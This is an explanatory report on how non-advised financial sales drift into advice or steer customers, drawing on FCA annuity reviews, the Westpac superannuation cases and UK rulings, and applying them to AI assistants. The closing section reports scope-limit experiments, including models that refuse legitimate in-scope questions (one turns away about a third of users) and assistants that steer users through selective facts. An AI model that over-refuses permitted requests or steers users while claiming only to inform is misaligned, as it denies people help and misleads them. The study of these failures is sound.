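The annuity reviews came closer to examining what customers heard. An annuity is an insurance contract that turns a pension pot into an income, usually for life, and at the time a buyer could not undo the purchase. Another insurer will often pay more than the company that already holds the pension. A smoker or someone with a medical condition may also qualify for an enhanced annuity, which pays more each year because the insurer expects to pay for fewer years. A customer who doesn't know these things can easily buy the wrong product without anyone recommending it.

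In February 2014 the FCA reported that 60% of annuity buyers stayed with their existing provider and that about 80% of those could have obtained a higher income elsewhere. The FCA's *Annuities sales practices* (TR14/20, 2014) then examined non-advised sales at eight firms with about 70% of the market. Supervisors read the documents that firms sent to customers approaching retirement and listened to calls from a sample of customers, covering September to November 2013. They also looked at scripts, training, staff incentives and commercial strategy. The sample of customers was not statistically significant, so the review could identify bad practices but not estimate how common they were.

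Documents were generally much better than phone calls. Most calls did not actively encourage customers to shop around. Some firms mentioned the option once, at the start, and some never mentioned it to certain customers. The FCA also gave examples of practices that could influence a customer's choice even though the customer formally made it.

| What a firm did | Where it was likely to lead the customer |
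|---|---|
| Did not bring up enhanced annuities unless the customer did | To a standard annuity |
| Stressed how long the customer would wait for a tax-free lump sum | To a standard annuity, which was quicker to arrange |
| Warned that delay could reduce income, but not that it could increase it | To an earlier purchase |
| Presented a restricted panel of insurers as a way to shop around | To an insurer on the panel |
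| Left uncorrected a belief that shopping around was costly and difficult | To the existing provider |

The first practice was one firm's deliberate strategy. It would have worked best on people who had never heard of enhanced annuities. In a survey for a related FCA study, 43% of those in bad health did not know that annuity income varies with life expectancy, although only 78 people were in that group. The second practice affected a customer who bought a standard annuity and who, as the firm knew, had a serious medical condition.

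An invented call shows how little a seller needs to say to sell an annuity. Joan is 65, smokes, and has £25,000 in a pension. Months ago her insurer sent her a thick pack that mentioned enhanced annuities on one page. She rings to ask how soon she can have her tax-free cash, and the handler tells her. When she asks what income the rest would buy, he quotes the firm's standard annuity. When she asks what to do next, he explains the form. All his answers are true, and he hasn't told her that the product suits her. Under ESMA's tests, it would be hard to find a recommendation in the call, except perhaps in his quoting only one product. The FCA later estimated that an average customer who missed out on an enhanced annuity in this way might lose £120 to £240 a year, or £1,800 to £3,600 over fifteen years.

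That estimate comes from the FCA's *Review of annuity sales practices* (2016), which tested whether the problems with enhanced annuities were widespread. It covered more than 1,200 sales made between May 2008 and April 2015, randomly sampled from firms with about two-thirds of the market. The firms reviewed their own sales under the FCA's instructions. They had an interest in finding few failures, but the FCA checked at least 10% of each firm's cases and, where it disagreed with the firm's assessment, asked the firm to revisit similar cases.

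The results were better than one might have expected from the first review. Firms often broke a rule during a sale, typically by failing to repeat an important message, but most customers still received enough information. The FCA found no evidence of an industry-wide failure. At a small number of firms, however, failings in many sales had probably led customers to buy a different product or not to shop around. The FCA told these firms to review their sales since July 2008 and pay compensation where due, and it later fined some insurers over annuity sales.

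The number of customers who lost money is uncertain because nobody contacted them for the review. The FCA estimated that 39% to 48% of those who bought a standard annuity from their existing provider would have qualified for an enhanced one. Poor conversations did not always lead to poor purchases. In the 2014 review, handlers often explained guaranteed annuity rates (valuable terms in some older pensions) badly, yet a high proportion of customers who had these rates used them.

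The serious failures typically happened on the telephone. Handlers answered only what customers asked and relied on the written pack to have covered everything else, though the customer might have received it long before. These calls therefore left out whatever customers did not know to ask about, and the firm still made the sale, even if the handlers seemed to be keeping well clear of advice.

### When any dialogue counted as advice

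A regulator can avoid classifying these conversations by treating all of them as advice. Britain did roughly this for mortgages after the Mortgage Market Review, an overhaul of home-lending rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Linklaters' *FCA seeks feedback on proposed mortgage reforms* explains that the resulting "interaction trigger" prohibited execution-only sales if the firm and the customer had an "interactive dialogue". With limited exceptions, a lender that interacted with a customer during a sale had to provide regulated advice.

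The rule was part of a regime that regulators had tightened because of the crisis, as Mondaq's *Mortgage reforms for growth and access and upcoming milestones* notes. It was also practical, because nobody had to decide whether "most people in your position fix for five years" was a recommendation. The customer would get advice, and the suitability duty would apply, whatever the salesperson said. The trigger also protected borrowers who discussed a mortgage with a lender and thought it had advised them.

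But the trigger also applied to harmless conversations. If a borrower who knew which mortgage she wanted asked for help with the purchase, it could become an advised sale. In 2019 the FCA concluded in a market study that the advice rules were limiting access to execution-only sales more than intended. It then changed the rules to allow more interaction, and in July 2025 it abolished the trigger. The FCA said this would make interactions easier and help customers get the right information and products. It also thought the market had changed since the crisis, and it could now rely on the Consumer Duty.

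Some respondents objected that vulnerable borrowers would make decisions without advice. The FCA replied that the benefits outweighed this concern and that the risk would be no greater than in existing execution-only sales (Tuahene, 2025, *FCA removes advice trigger for mortgages and eases some affordability requirements*). This reply is not entirely convincing, because existing execution-only customers had mostly bought without a conversation, and the objection was about what a conversation might do. The FCA had accepted that its plans might affect the total amount of advice given (Jones, 2025, *FCA confirms simplified mortgage rules*).

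The FCA had also proposed to drop the "positive election", a step in which customers who have had a dialogue choose to go ahead without advice. It kept the step after respondents warned that such customers might think they had been advised, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA PS25/11 Mortgage Rule Review* (2025). Customers must confirm that they understand what they lose without the suitability rules and that they want to proceed, according to Linklaters' *FCA implements first phase of Mortgage Rule Review*. Firms must also consider what procedures they need to identify execution-only customers who may need advice or other support to avoid foreseeable harm.

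As a policy trial, this provides limited evidence about drift. While the trigger was in force, a dialogue usually led to an advised sale, so there were few non-advised conversations in which to observe drift. The FCA abolished the trigger because it judged the costs too high, which doesn't show that sales staff could talk to borrowers without advising them. Future comparisons will be difficult too, because lenders can choose whether to use the new freedom, and those that do may differ from those that don't.

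The old rule would be a poor model for assistants. Every exchange with an assistant is a dialogue, so under such a rule a lender's assistant could hardly help a borrower through a purchase without giving regulated advice. The positive election is easier to copy, but it works partly because the customer commits at a definite point in a mortgage sale. A user who asks a general-purpose assistant about mortgages may never reach that point in the conversation, and may act on the answer later, somewhere else.

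### How strong the evidence of drift is

None of these reviews counted how often a non-advised conversation turned into a recommendation. The direct evidence that this happens is an unknown number of designs that the FSA saw in 2008 and the precautions one call centre took in 2014. This shows that regulators and firms considered the risk real, but not that it happened often.

The evidence that firms steered customers without recommending anything is much stronger. Two reviews covering a large part of the annuity market found the same weakness in telephone calls, and the second used random samples. But the serious failures were concentrated in a few firms. This suggests that non-advised selling does not always fail, and that results depend heavily on how a firm trains its staff, what it tells them to say, and whether it checks their work.

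Joan's handler gave her a selection of facts that left her with one obvious thing to do. He did not move from information to recommendation, so the annuity findings do not prove drift in the strict sense. A supervisor could still criticise his selection under the rules on fair communication, without deciding whether it was advice. An AI assistant can fail by drifting into recommendations or by selecting facts in this way, and a test that only searches its answers for recommendations would miss the selective answers.

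### What carries over to software

Learning the customer's goals, narrowing the options, offering reassurance, and having an interest in the sale all push a human seller towards recommending. Some of these pressures apply to an AI assistant more than others.

Asking customers about their goals is the clearest way for a guided sale to become advice, because any later preference for a product will look tailored to their answers. Automating the process doesn't stop it from being advice. In GC14/3, the FCA reasoned that a website involves opinion and skill, "albeit automated", when it uses personal facts to select particular products to display. The same risk applies in full to AI assistants. A language model selects products more freely than any filter, because nobody has fixed in advance which products it will show for a given set of facts.

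AI assistants can also narrow the options a customer hears about, though not always for the same reason as the firms. An annuity seller talked about annuities because his firm sold them, and most of the firms' calls about retirement income covered little else. A bank's assistant may face the same limit if the bank gives it only the bank's own products to discuss. A general-purpose assistant has no product range, but it has to keep its answers short. If a user asks about global index funds and gets three names out of hundreds, that selection is already much like a recommendation. Some of the self-directed investors in the FCA's customer research relied on filtered lists of recommended funds as a shortcut, and users could easily treat a chatbot's three names the same way.

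The reviews contain less about reassurance. Firms told the FCA that most customers would not buy an investment purely online because they wanted a person to confirm that they were making the right decision. This is evidence of demand for reassurance, but it comes from firms explaining why simplified advice had not taken off. None of the reviews measured how often sellers gave that confirmation. If the firms were right, customers tend to ask for it near the end, after they have settled on a product. A seller who then replies "Yes, that sounds sensible" is commenting on a specific investment after hearing the customer's circumstances. Software can give the same reply as easily as a person can, and users who would once have had to telephone can now ask for it at any hour.

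Sales incentives carry over least directly from human sellers to AI assistants. In the 2014 annuity review, the FCA described a firm that saw the industry's new code on retirement choices as a threat to its business and responded with a programme of regular contact to ease customers through retirement and keep them. The pay of the executive responsible for selling annuities to existing customers depended partly on how many they bought. The FCA noted that the link between firms' retention strategies and customers' behaviour was not always clear, so even among human sellers, incentives are a plausible but unproven cause. A model earns no bonus, but the firm that deploys it has the same reasons to keep customers, and could build them into the assistant's instructions or into the measures the firm uses to judge success. The maker of a general-purpose assistant has no obvious stake in which annuity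 Joan buys, unless it earns money from advertising or referrals.

Answering only what the customer asks may be the most important habit for software to avoid. Human handlers fell into it through poor training and weak scripts. An assistant can fall into it because a direct answer is usually what the user wants. If Joan asks a chatbot how soon she can have her lump sum, answering only that question, however promptly and accurately, would repeat the handler's mistake. The habit is easier to fix in software, however. A firm could require its assistant to mention enhanced annuities and other providers in every conversation about buying an annuity. The assistant wouldn't need to know whether Joan smokes, because telling every customer that smokers may get more is information, not advice.

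Some of the human failures should be easier to fix in software. In the annuity calls, handlers often read from a script and could not put it into plainer language when a customer was confused, which a language model does readily. The call centre that recorded every call still needed people to listen to the recordings, whereas a firm can check every transcript from its assistant automatically. But a fault in a model can affect far more customers than one badly trained handler, and firms feared this kind of systemic mis-selling from automated advice in 2014.

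Checking an assistant's answers can also hide how well it performs on its own. Several of the firms offering simplified advice in TR14/10 had added extra compliance checks to their streamlined processes before and after each sale. The FCA found it difficult to tell whether the processes would consistently produce suitable advice without those checks. The same problem arises if a bank tests its assistant while staff review the answers and then launches it without them, because the test results would reflect the reviewers' work as well as the assistant's.

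## Enforcement cases and court rulings on sales described as advice-free

Courts and ombudsmen have to decide whether a firm advised a particular customer, often from a recording or a chain of emails. Supervisors seldom have to, since they look for patterns across many sales. The most detailed record comes from Australia, where three courts examined what callers from two subsidiaries of the bank Westpac said after telling customers that the call would not take account of their personal needs.

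### Westpac's courtesy calls

Australians save for retirement in superannuation funds, and someone who has changed jobs a few times may have accounts in several. The two subsidiaries, Westpac Securities Administration and BT Funds Management, ran such funds. Between May 2013 and September 2016, they tried to persuade members to move money from other funds into their Westpac accounts. They wrote to members offering a free search for other accounts, and employees in the Super Activation Team followed up by phone.

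Combining accounts can save a member from paying several sets of fees. It can also trigger an exit charge, cancel insurance that came with the old account, or move money from a better fund to a worse one. Nobody can tell which of these will happen without looking at the member's other funds, and the callers didn't ask what those funds charged.

The companies' licences allowed them to give general advice but not personal advice. Under Australian law, a recommendation or opinion meant to influence a decision about a financial product is advice. The advice is personal if the provider has considered at least one of the customer's objectives, financial situation and needs, or if a reasonable person might expect the provider to have done so. Any other advice is general, and a provider can give it with a warning that it was prepared without considering the customer's circumstances. A provider of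 personal advice must act in the customer's best interests and supply a written statement of advice.

*Australian Securities and Investment Commission v Westpac Securities Administration Limited* (2019), the Federal Court of Australia's judgment on the first appeal, reproduces the calls. One woman, Customer 1, had asked for the free search but had not said she wanted to move anything. On 3 October 2014 a member of the team rang her for what he called a quick courtesy call. He said he would like to help her bring her accounts together and potentially save on fees. He then gave the disclaimer that "everything discussed today is general in nature" and would not take her personal financial needs into account. She said that was not a problem.

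He asked why she had wanted the search and what she saw as the main benefits of having everything in one place. She mentioned fees and said that you lose little bits of money when they are all over the place. He summed this up as manageability and saving on fees, and she agreed. He told her those were his clients' two main reasons for combining their accounts, and that it made "a lot more sense from a management point of view". He said he could do it over the phone straight away if she gave him her tax file number, and she went to find it. When they spoke again about half an hour later, he repeated the disclaimer, took the number and arranged the transfer. He said everything would soon be in one spot, "nice and organised for you".

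At no point did he say "I recommend that you move your money". Most of his statements were hedged, and some were plainly true.

### The script behind the calls

The callers followed a document called the QM Framework, which divided each call into four phases: opening the call, gathering information, presenting the service and closing the sale. In the second phase, callers asked what mattered to the customer. In the third, they linked the answer to the benefits of the transfer and used "social proofing", telling customers that many other people felt the same way. In the fourth, they dealt with objections and tried to get a decision on the call. A caller who accepted an objection without questioning it or trying to overcome it scored zero for that part.

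The same document told callers not to give personal advice, and a caller who left out the disclaimer failed the call automatically. About 15% of a caller's bonus depended on scores under the framework and about 30% on the money the caller brought in. Too many compliance failures made a caller ineligible for a bonus.

A Westpac training presentation also gave staff a proper answer to use if a customer asked whether the caller recommended a transfer. The caller was to say that they could not advise on this, list things that an adviser would consider, including exit fees, insurance and whether the customer's employer could pay into the chosen fund, and offer to refer the customer to an adviser. But Justice Jagot, one of the appeal judges, noted that of these considerations, only the loss of insurance came up in the calls before the court.

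A sales coach's email shows how the team understood compliance in practice. The Federal Court of Australia's later judgment on penalty, *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Securities Administration Limited* (2021), quotes his reminder that telling customers they *will* save on fees counts as advice. He suggested saying that they "may" or could "potentially" save, which would leave customers to make up their own minds. Justice O'Bryan saw this as technical avoidance of a legal duty. The judge did not blame the coach, whom Westpac had put in charge of compliance but, as far as the evidence showed, had not trained for it.

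A developer can easily create the same conflict between training and script in an AI assistant. A firm might instruct its assistant never to give advice, then adjust it to score well on customer satisfaction and completed applications. Even if the firm meant the instruction, the rest of the system would push the assistant toward giving advice. In Westpac's case, O'Bryan found that the callers who gave personal advice had done what the script told them to do.

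### Why the courts found personal advice

The regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued over calls to 15 customers. The trial judge, Justice Gleeson, found in 2018 that one call contained no advice, so later judgments concern the other 14. She held that the advice in those calls was general, partly because the callers had said they would not consider personal needs, charged nothing, and evidently knew little about the customers' finances. She also thought that comparing a customer's reasons with other people's did not amount to considering that customer's own circumstances. She still found that the companies had breached their duty to act efficiently, honestly and fairly.

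The appeal court disagreed with her on personal advice. Chief Justice Allsop accepted that the callers had not really considered anyone's objectives, because they were following a script. He also thought the opinions about fees and manageability, taken alone, were general advice. But over the call as a whole, the caller implicitly recommended going ahead, after asking for the customer's goals and leading the customer to a decision. A reasonable person would expect the caller to have taken those goals into account.

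The High Court of Australia settled the matter in *Westpac Securities Administration Ltd v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2021), where all five judges agreed that the advice was personal. Westpac had argued that to "consider" someone's objectives means to evaluate them actively. According to the court's summary, the word means only "took account of", and taking account of one aspect of a person's objectives, finances or needs is enough. The court also held that a goal nearly everyone shares, such as lower fees, can still be personal.

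*High Court finds for ASIC in case about personal financial advice*, a CommBar Matters note by Australian barristers, goes through how the majority answered the trial judge's three main reasons.

- The disclaimer did not change the character of the recommendation, which was about the customer's own situation. It also did not change what the call would lead the customer to expect.
- The lack of a charge was at best neutral, because customers were already paying Westpac fees for their superannuation.
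- The callers' ignorance of the rest of a customer's finances did not help, because advice can be personal without being comprehensive.

Justice Gordon agreed with the result and looked more closely at the timing of the warning. In a passage quoted by ASIC (2021), she pointed out that callers gave the warning once at the beginning, then asked customers directly about their personal objectives, and never encouraged them to get personal advice before deciding. ASIC also objected in its *Respondent's submissions* (2020) that the callers left out a standard statement that the advice might not be appropriate for the customer. It suggested that including this statement would have undercut the social proofing.

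The questions, the confirmation and the offer to carry out the transfer together created an impression that the opening disclaimer could not remove. Allsop gave particular weight to the offer. He thought Westpac might have avoided giving personal advice if its callers had left customers to think about their own position and accept later if they wished.

This sequence is ordinary for an AI assistant. A user gives a reason for wanting to do something, and the assistant says it is a good one, adds that many people do the same, and offers to fill in the form. A developer might see each step as polite. If a bank's assistant did this with a pension transfer, the bank would have trouble distinguishing the exchange from Customer 1's call, whatever notice appeared on the screen. The bank also couldn't escape by proving that its model never considered the customer's answers, because the Australian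 test can be met if a reasonable customer might expect the bank to have considered their circumstances.

The case is weaker authority for general-purpose assistants because the High Court relied on the customers' existing relationship with Westpac and on its expertise in superannuation. The court's remark about the free service also depended on the fees that customers already paid. A court could treat a free chatbot with no stake in any fund differently, although a user who has paid for a subscription and stored personal details with the chatbot would more closely resemble Westpac's customers.

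### The penalty, and how little the customers lost

In August 2021 the court ordered the companies to pay A$10.5 million, or A$750,000 for each of the 14 breaches of the best-interests rules. The maximum was A$1 million per breach. Westpac did not oppose the amount.

The 14 customers had moved small sums, between about A$1,000 and A$41,000 each, and the companies had earned A$13,591 in percentage fees on the money. By Westpac's calculations, seven customers had done better in the Westpac fund than they would have in their old one and seven had done worse, with the worst off losing about A$1,200. According to Federal Court of Australia records, the customers had no chance to challenge these figures, and the judge did not adopt them as findings. He treated the exposure to risk as a harm in itself, because the companies had urged people to transfer without knowing whether transferring would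 help them.

An even split between gains and losses is roughly what one would expect if the recommendation were unrelated to the funds' merits, although 14 cases are far too few to prove it. The gains also show that a customer can make money after receiving unlawful advice.

### Two British fines for leaving things out

In 2019, the FCA fined two British insurers, Standard Life Assurance and Prudential, for running non-advised annuity sales badly, in ways that kept customers from hearing what they needed to know. The annuity review TR14/20 had found the same problems. Like the Westpac case, both cases involved phone calls with existing customers, sales bonuses and a decision about retirement money, but the FCA did not fine the insurers for giving advice without permission.

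| | Westpac subsidiaries | Standard Life | Prudential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main failing | Personal advice that was unlicensed and not in customers' best interests | Poor control of what callers told customers about enhanced annuities and shopping around | Failure to tell customers consistently that they might do better elsewhere |
| Period | May 2013 to September 2016 (whole campaign) | July 2008 to May 2016 | July 2008 to September 2017 |
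| Penalty | A$10.5 million | £30,792,500 | £23,875,000 |
| Redress by the date of the decision | None yet paid | About £25.3 million paid to 15,302 customers | About £110 million offered to 17,240 customers |

Omissions can be costly, as the insurers' redress figures show. Prudential's offers average more than £6,000 per customer, including increases to future annuity payments. The largest payment Westpac proposed to any of the 14 customers was about A$2,200.

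The FCA's *Final Notice* (2019) to Standard Life describes several calls. In January 2012 a customer told a call handler about a medical condition. The handler checked with a colleague and learned that the condition would not qualify for an enhanced annuity from Standard Life, but did not mention that another insurer might pay more for it. A second handler explained the right to shop around. The customer had seen little variation among the options in Standard Life's pack and supposed that staying with Standard Life would not be "a huge mistake", and the handler agreed.

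A lawyer could argue that this agreement was an implied recommendation, because it endorsed a specific choice after the customer had disclosed a relevant fact. The FCA did not need to decide whether it was. It criticised the handler for undermining the written information that Standard Life had sent, and it based the fine on two broad principles that require firms to control their affairs responsibly and to treat customers fairly.

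Some of Standard Life's wording worked against the disclosure it had to make. A 2011 document told handlers to say that customers could shop around, then talk about the insurer's financial strength and add that "you only get what you pay for". If the customer still wanted to look elsewhere, the handler could offer help "if it's only best rates you want to look for". Another document from that year told handlers to explain the right to shop around only if the customer raised it. It also supplied a line about freezing today's value and guaranteeing the rate in case the market dropped tomorrow. The line was accurate, but it pressured the customer to buy at once.

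For much of the period, however, Standard Life gave its call handlers too little scripting. Its guidelines were so general that handlers wrote their own notes for calls, and nobody formally checked those notes. In 2009 it told handlers to explain "all options" to customers with a shortened life expectancy, but not how to identify those customers. The FCA objected to the combination of wide discretion, weak monitoring and large bonuses. Over the whole period, 21.9% of handlers earned bonuses larger than their basic salary.

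According to the FCA, Prudential's handlers could earn an extra 37% of their base salary and win spa breaks or weekend holidays. Prudential knew that many customers could get a higher income elsewhere, but the documents it gave handlers created a significant risk that they would not mention this or would discourage customers from looking.

Westpac's callers followed a detailed script into personal advice, while Standard Life's handlers often had hardly any script and left out information. These cases don't settle how tightly a firm should control its assistant's wording, because a detailed script can itself be flawed, and a loose one needs someone to check what customers are actually told. Although it earns no bonus, a language model given a short instruction such as "explain the options fairly" is in much the same position as a Standard Life handler in 2009.

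### One emailed question about risk

In *Rubenstein v HSBC Bank Plc* (2011), a case in the English High Court of Justice, the bank gave advice while answering a customer's questions. In August 2005 Adrian Rubenstein, a solicitor, was about to receive £1.25 million from the sale of his family's home. He and his wife planned to rent while they looked for another, and he wanted a good interest rate and quick access to the money. The bank put him in touch with Matthew Marsden, one of its financial advisers, who mentioned an investment bond from the insurer AIG and emailed him a brochure with two interest rates.

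The bond offered 14 funds. Marsden quoted rates for only one, the slightly riskier of the two with variable rates, and did not say which fund it was. Rubenstein then wrote that he and his wife could not afford any risk to the capital, and asked what risk the product carried. Marsden replied that the bank viewed it as "the same as cash deposited in one of our accounts". Rubenstein put all the money into the fund whose rates Marsden had quoted.

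The fund was not the same as cash because its value depended on what its assets would sell for if many investors withdrew at once, as they did in September 2008. AIG's life insurance arm suspended withdrawals on the day the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. Rubenstein eventually got his money out with a capital loss of about £180,000.

HSBC argued that this was an execution-only sale, but its paperwork was inconclusive. One form offered a choice between a service with a recommendation and one without, and nobody had ticked either box. Another described a fee for advice, which the bank never collected.

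Judge Havelock-Allan found that Marsden had advised Rubenstein. He explained that information becomes advice if it comes with a value judgement about the client's decision, or if a value judgement lay behind the choice of what to tell the client. Marsden had done both. He had considered three products from the bank's approved list, ruled out two, and presented the third. When Rubenstein asked about risk, Marsden compared the product to cash, which was the comparison that mattered to someone who could not afford a loss. The judge also found that Rubenstein had made no real choice of his own beyond preferring the fund to a bank deposit.

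By the time Rubenstein's case against HSBC reached the Court of Appeal, the bank no longer disputed that its service had been advisory, according to Mondaq's *The not so remote risks of recommendations*. The remaining arguments were about negligence and loss. Mondaq's *Have Financial Advisers Been Let Off The Hook* explains that the trial judge had considered the 2008 crisis too remote a possibility to make the bank liable for its effects. Littleton Chambers' *Negligent investment advice and foreseeability and remoteness of loss* calls the appeal court's decision a significantly more substantial victory for Rubenstein.

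The trial judge also held that Rubenstein's failure to study the product more closely did not justify reducing his claim. He thought it would be going too far to blame a client who asks the critical question about risk and accepts the answer. People often ask chatbots this question. An assistant that replies "this fund is about as safe as cash" may sound as if it is reporting a fact, but it has weighed the risk on the user's behalf. It would be safer to explain what could make the fund lose value or stop withdrawals, and how its legal protection differs from a deposit's.

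### When the small print wins

Disclaimers sometimes protect sellers in court. In Crestsign v NatWest (2014), a property company complained that the bank had sold it an unsuitable interest-rate swap, a contract meant to shield a borrower from rising rates. The High Court in London found that the bank's salesman had recommended the product and that his advice was negligent. The company still lost, because the bank had stated in its documents that it was not acting as an adviser. The judge held that these terms defined the relationship, so the bank had not taken on legal responsibility for the advice.

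The result differed from Rubenstein partly because NatWest's terms were clear, while HSBC's paperwork had blank boxes, and partly because the customers had different legal rights. A private person who loses money because a firm breaks the regulator's rules has a statutory right to sue, which Rubenstein could use. A company that buys a product in the course of its business generally lacks that right, so it has to rely on contract and negligence, where agreed terms matter much more.

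In Crestsign, the court found that the statement "we do not give advice" was false, but whether the customer could make the firm pay was a separate question. A provider of an AI assistant might reasonably adopt such a term to limit its liability, and the term might work, at least against business customers. That would not be evidence that the assistant refrains from advising. Anyone judging the provider's honesty should look at what the assistant tells people, as the judge looked at what the salesman said.

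A British ombudsman was less willing to accept a firm's own account of its service in decision DRN 4405232, which the lawyers Tolond and Martin summarise. Mr C had switched his pension from a Prudential fund to one managed by a business connected with the firm, and he complained that the new fund was too risky and had performed badly. The firm said that its representative had given him only information, that Mr C had responded to a marketing offer, and that he must have known this because he worked in the industry and was authorised by the FCA.

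The firm's main evidence that it hadn't advised Mr C was the lack of a suitability report, which its procedures required whenever a representative gave advice. The ombudsman rejected this reasoning, since a firm can give advice without following the rules for doing so.

The outcome then depended on who had made the switch. The firm said that Mr C had used the representative's computer because his phone wasn't working. Mr C produced evidence that he had been at his own desk, 40 miles away, when someone authorised the switch from that computer. The ombudsman concluded that the representative had recommended the fund and then moved the money himself using Mr C's login details. The firm argued that the representative had broken its rules and so had not acted on its behalf. The ombudsman rejected this argument too, because the firm had presented him to the public as its representative, including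 on the FCA register.

The ombudsman had been prepared to accept in some similar cases that nobody gave advice, so customers do not automatically win these disputes. Tolond and Martin complain that such decisions leave firms without legal certainty, and they have a point, since small differences in the facts can change the result. A bank would have some trouble using the firm's arguments to defend an AI assistant. Arguing that it told the assistant not to advise would resemble the firm's argument about internal procedures, and arguing that it had no suitability record would repeat the argument the ombudsman rejected. The evidence would at least be better, because a complete log would record what the assistant wrote and whether it submitted the application.

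### Software accused of advising

In Re Market Wizard Systems (UK) Ltd (1998), an English court held that buy and sell signals produced by a computer program were investment advice, even though nobody at the company had to compose each signal for the user who received it. The company had sold the program without being authorised to carry on investment business, and the court ordered it to be wound up. The FCA's informal advice on trading signals in 2025 follows the same approach.

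The ruling removes an AI provider's simplest defence, that only people can give advice, but it does not settle how the law treats a general-purpose assistant. Market Wizard's program was made to tell people when to trade, so its seller could hardly claim that the advice was unintended. A chatbot's maker could argue that it supplied a tool for writing and research, and that the user brought up shares.

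An app can also influence customers without giving them a definite signal. In December 2020 the Massachusetts securities regulator brought a case against Robinhood, a broker whose customers trade for themselves on their phones. The complaint concerned features such as lists of popular shares, notifications that encouraged customers to return to the app, and digital confetti after a trade. The state had adopted a stricter conduct rule for brokers that make recommendations, and it argued partly that Robinhood's prompts could make the company subject to that rule. Robinhood said it did not make recommendations.

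Massachusetts's highest court upheld the rule in 2023, but decided only whether the regulator had the power to make it. Robinhood settled for $7.5 million in January 2024, which left open whether the regulator was right to treat the design of an app as a possible recommendation. It would be hard to show that a list of the most traded shares, identical for every user, meets the personal-fit part of ESMA's five tests. The regulator would have a much easier case against a notification that an assistant writes for one user after months of conversations about her savings.

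A law firm in Illinois sued DoNotPay, an American company that advertised its product as a "robot lawyer", for practising law without a licence. A federal court dismissed the suit in November 2023 because the law firm had not shown that DoNotPay had injured it, so the court did not have to decide whether the product practised law. The Federal Trade Commission later took action against DoNotPay for deceptive advertising, because the company had not tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer.

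A licensing claim depends on evidence of what the software did for a particular person, whereas an advertising claim depends on whether the company had support for what it told the public. An advertising claim could be useful when a company promises that its assistant will *not* do something. A regulator could ask what testing supported the statement "this assistant does not give advice" without having to decide whether every borderline conversation contained advice. None of these software cases tested that argument.

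### Why nobody can calculate a rate from these cases

The Westpac case does not provide a reliable estimate of how often the calls included personal advice. The courts found personal advice in 14 of the 15 calls that ASIC sued over, or 93%, but ASIC chose which customers to include, and a regulator has every reason to bring its strongest examples. Dividing 14 by the total number of members the team spoke to, about 95,682, gives 0.015%, but this assumes that every call the court did not examine was lawful.

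The judge who set the penalty said it was not known whether, or how far, the other calls had broken the law, so he would not take into account the almost A$650 million that the campaigns added to Westpac's funds. More than 31,000 customers moved their other superannuation or paid in extra money, but some of them may have had quite different conversations. The calls shared a script, so many probably resembled Customer 1's, though the 15 in evidence followed it only "to varying extents".

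Westpac proposed using software to search recordings of the relevant calls for phrases like those in the proven cases, and compensating customers who had potentially received personal advice. Such a search covers far more conversations than a trial can, but it could miss a caller who made the same recommendation in other words. Searching an AI assistant's logs this way would have the same serious limitation.

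Cases that start with a customer's complaint are selected differently. Rubenstein wrote to HSBC after his money was at risk, and Mr C complained about a fund that had performed badly. If either investment had done well, there would probably have been no dispute, even though the conversation would have been the same. The seven Westpac customers who gained from their transfers had also received unlicensed advice, and without ASIC's investigation they might never have had a reason to find out.

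## Experiments on whether models keep to an assigned scope

Experiments might show how often models drift from an assigned scope, which court cases cannot do. An experimenter can choose the conversations, run each one a hundred times, and change a single feature between runs. Several research groups ran such experiments on language models in 2025 and 2026, but they mostly tested limits that are easier to keep than a promise not to give advice.

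A scope limit is an instruction or design feature that confines an assistant to certain topics or kinds of answer. A bank, for example, might want its assistant to discuss savings but not football, and to explain savings options without recommending any. Experimenters have studied limits on topics far more than limits on kinds of answer.

### How developers limit an assistant

The easiest way to assign a scope is with a system prompt, text that the operator gives the model before the user's first message and that the user normally doesn't see. A bank might use one to tell its assistant to explain the bank's funds but never recommend one. The model still has to classify sentences such as "the cheaper fund leaves more of your money invested" as explanation or recommendation. Meanwhile, the user keeps sending messages, often asking for a recommendation.

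A developer can also train the limit into the model so it applies without a reminder, but training covers fewer situations than users produce. *DIAL* (2026) describes a way to train models to follow an instruction to an adjustable degree. The training used only single replies, and over turns 2 to 10 of a conversation the model scored 0.65 points lower than on the same requests asked alone. The researchers then added one to four unrelated earlier turns before half the training requests. The retrained model scored between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout a ten-turn conversation, while the original had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth turn.

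An output classifier is a second model that checks a draft reply and blocks it if it looks like advice. If it checks one reply at a time, it can miss a recommendation that builds up over several. Martin, the invented saver, is choosing between two Larkfield funds. The assistant might tell him that shares suit money he won't need for fifteen years, and two replies later that only Larkfield World consists entirely of shares. Either reply could pass as an explanation, but together they amount to a recommendation of Larkfield World. A classifier strict enough to catch this may also block much harmless explanation.

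The strictest method is to let the assistant choose only from passages that compliance staff have approved. Staff can read every passage in advance, as they can with a decision tree, but they can't foresee every context in which a passage will appear. A fact about a fund can become a hint once a customer has described his plans. The assistant can also pick an accurate passage and leave out the one that matters, as Joan's annuity handler did on the telephone.

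### Refusing questions on the wrong subject

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests of topic limits. The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 specialised assistants, including a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each prompt set out the assistant's role, what it could and could not do, a standard reply for out-of-scope questions, and some sample answers. Each assistant received 50 questions it should answer and 3,351 it should refuse. The researchers repeated this with 20 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and six commercial ones.

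The table gives results in English for ordinary questions, without the disguised versions that the researchers used to simulate attacks.

| Model | Questions within scope that it answered | Off-topic questions that it refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
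| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5% | 25.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |

The strongest models of 2025 almost always kept to their assigned scope, while some of the small, cheap models that a firm might prefer for customer service were very poor at it. Both columns matter because a model can score well on one and badly on the other. GPT-4o mini has an excellent refusal rate, but it also turned away about a third of the people it was supposed to help.

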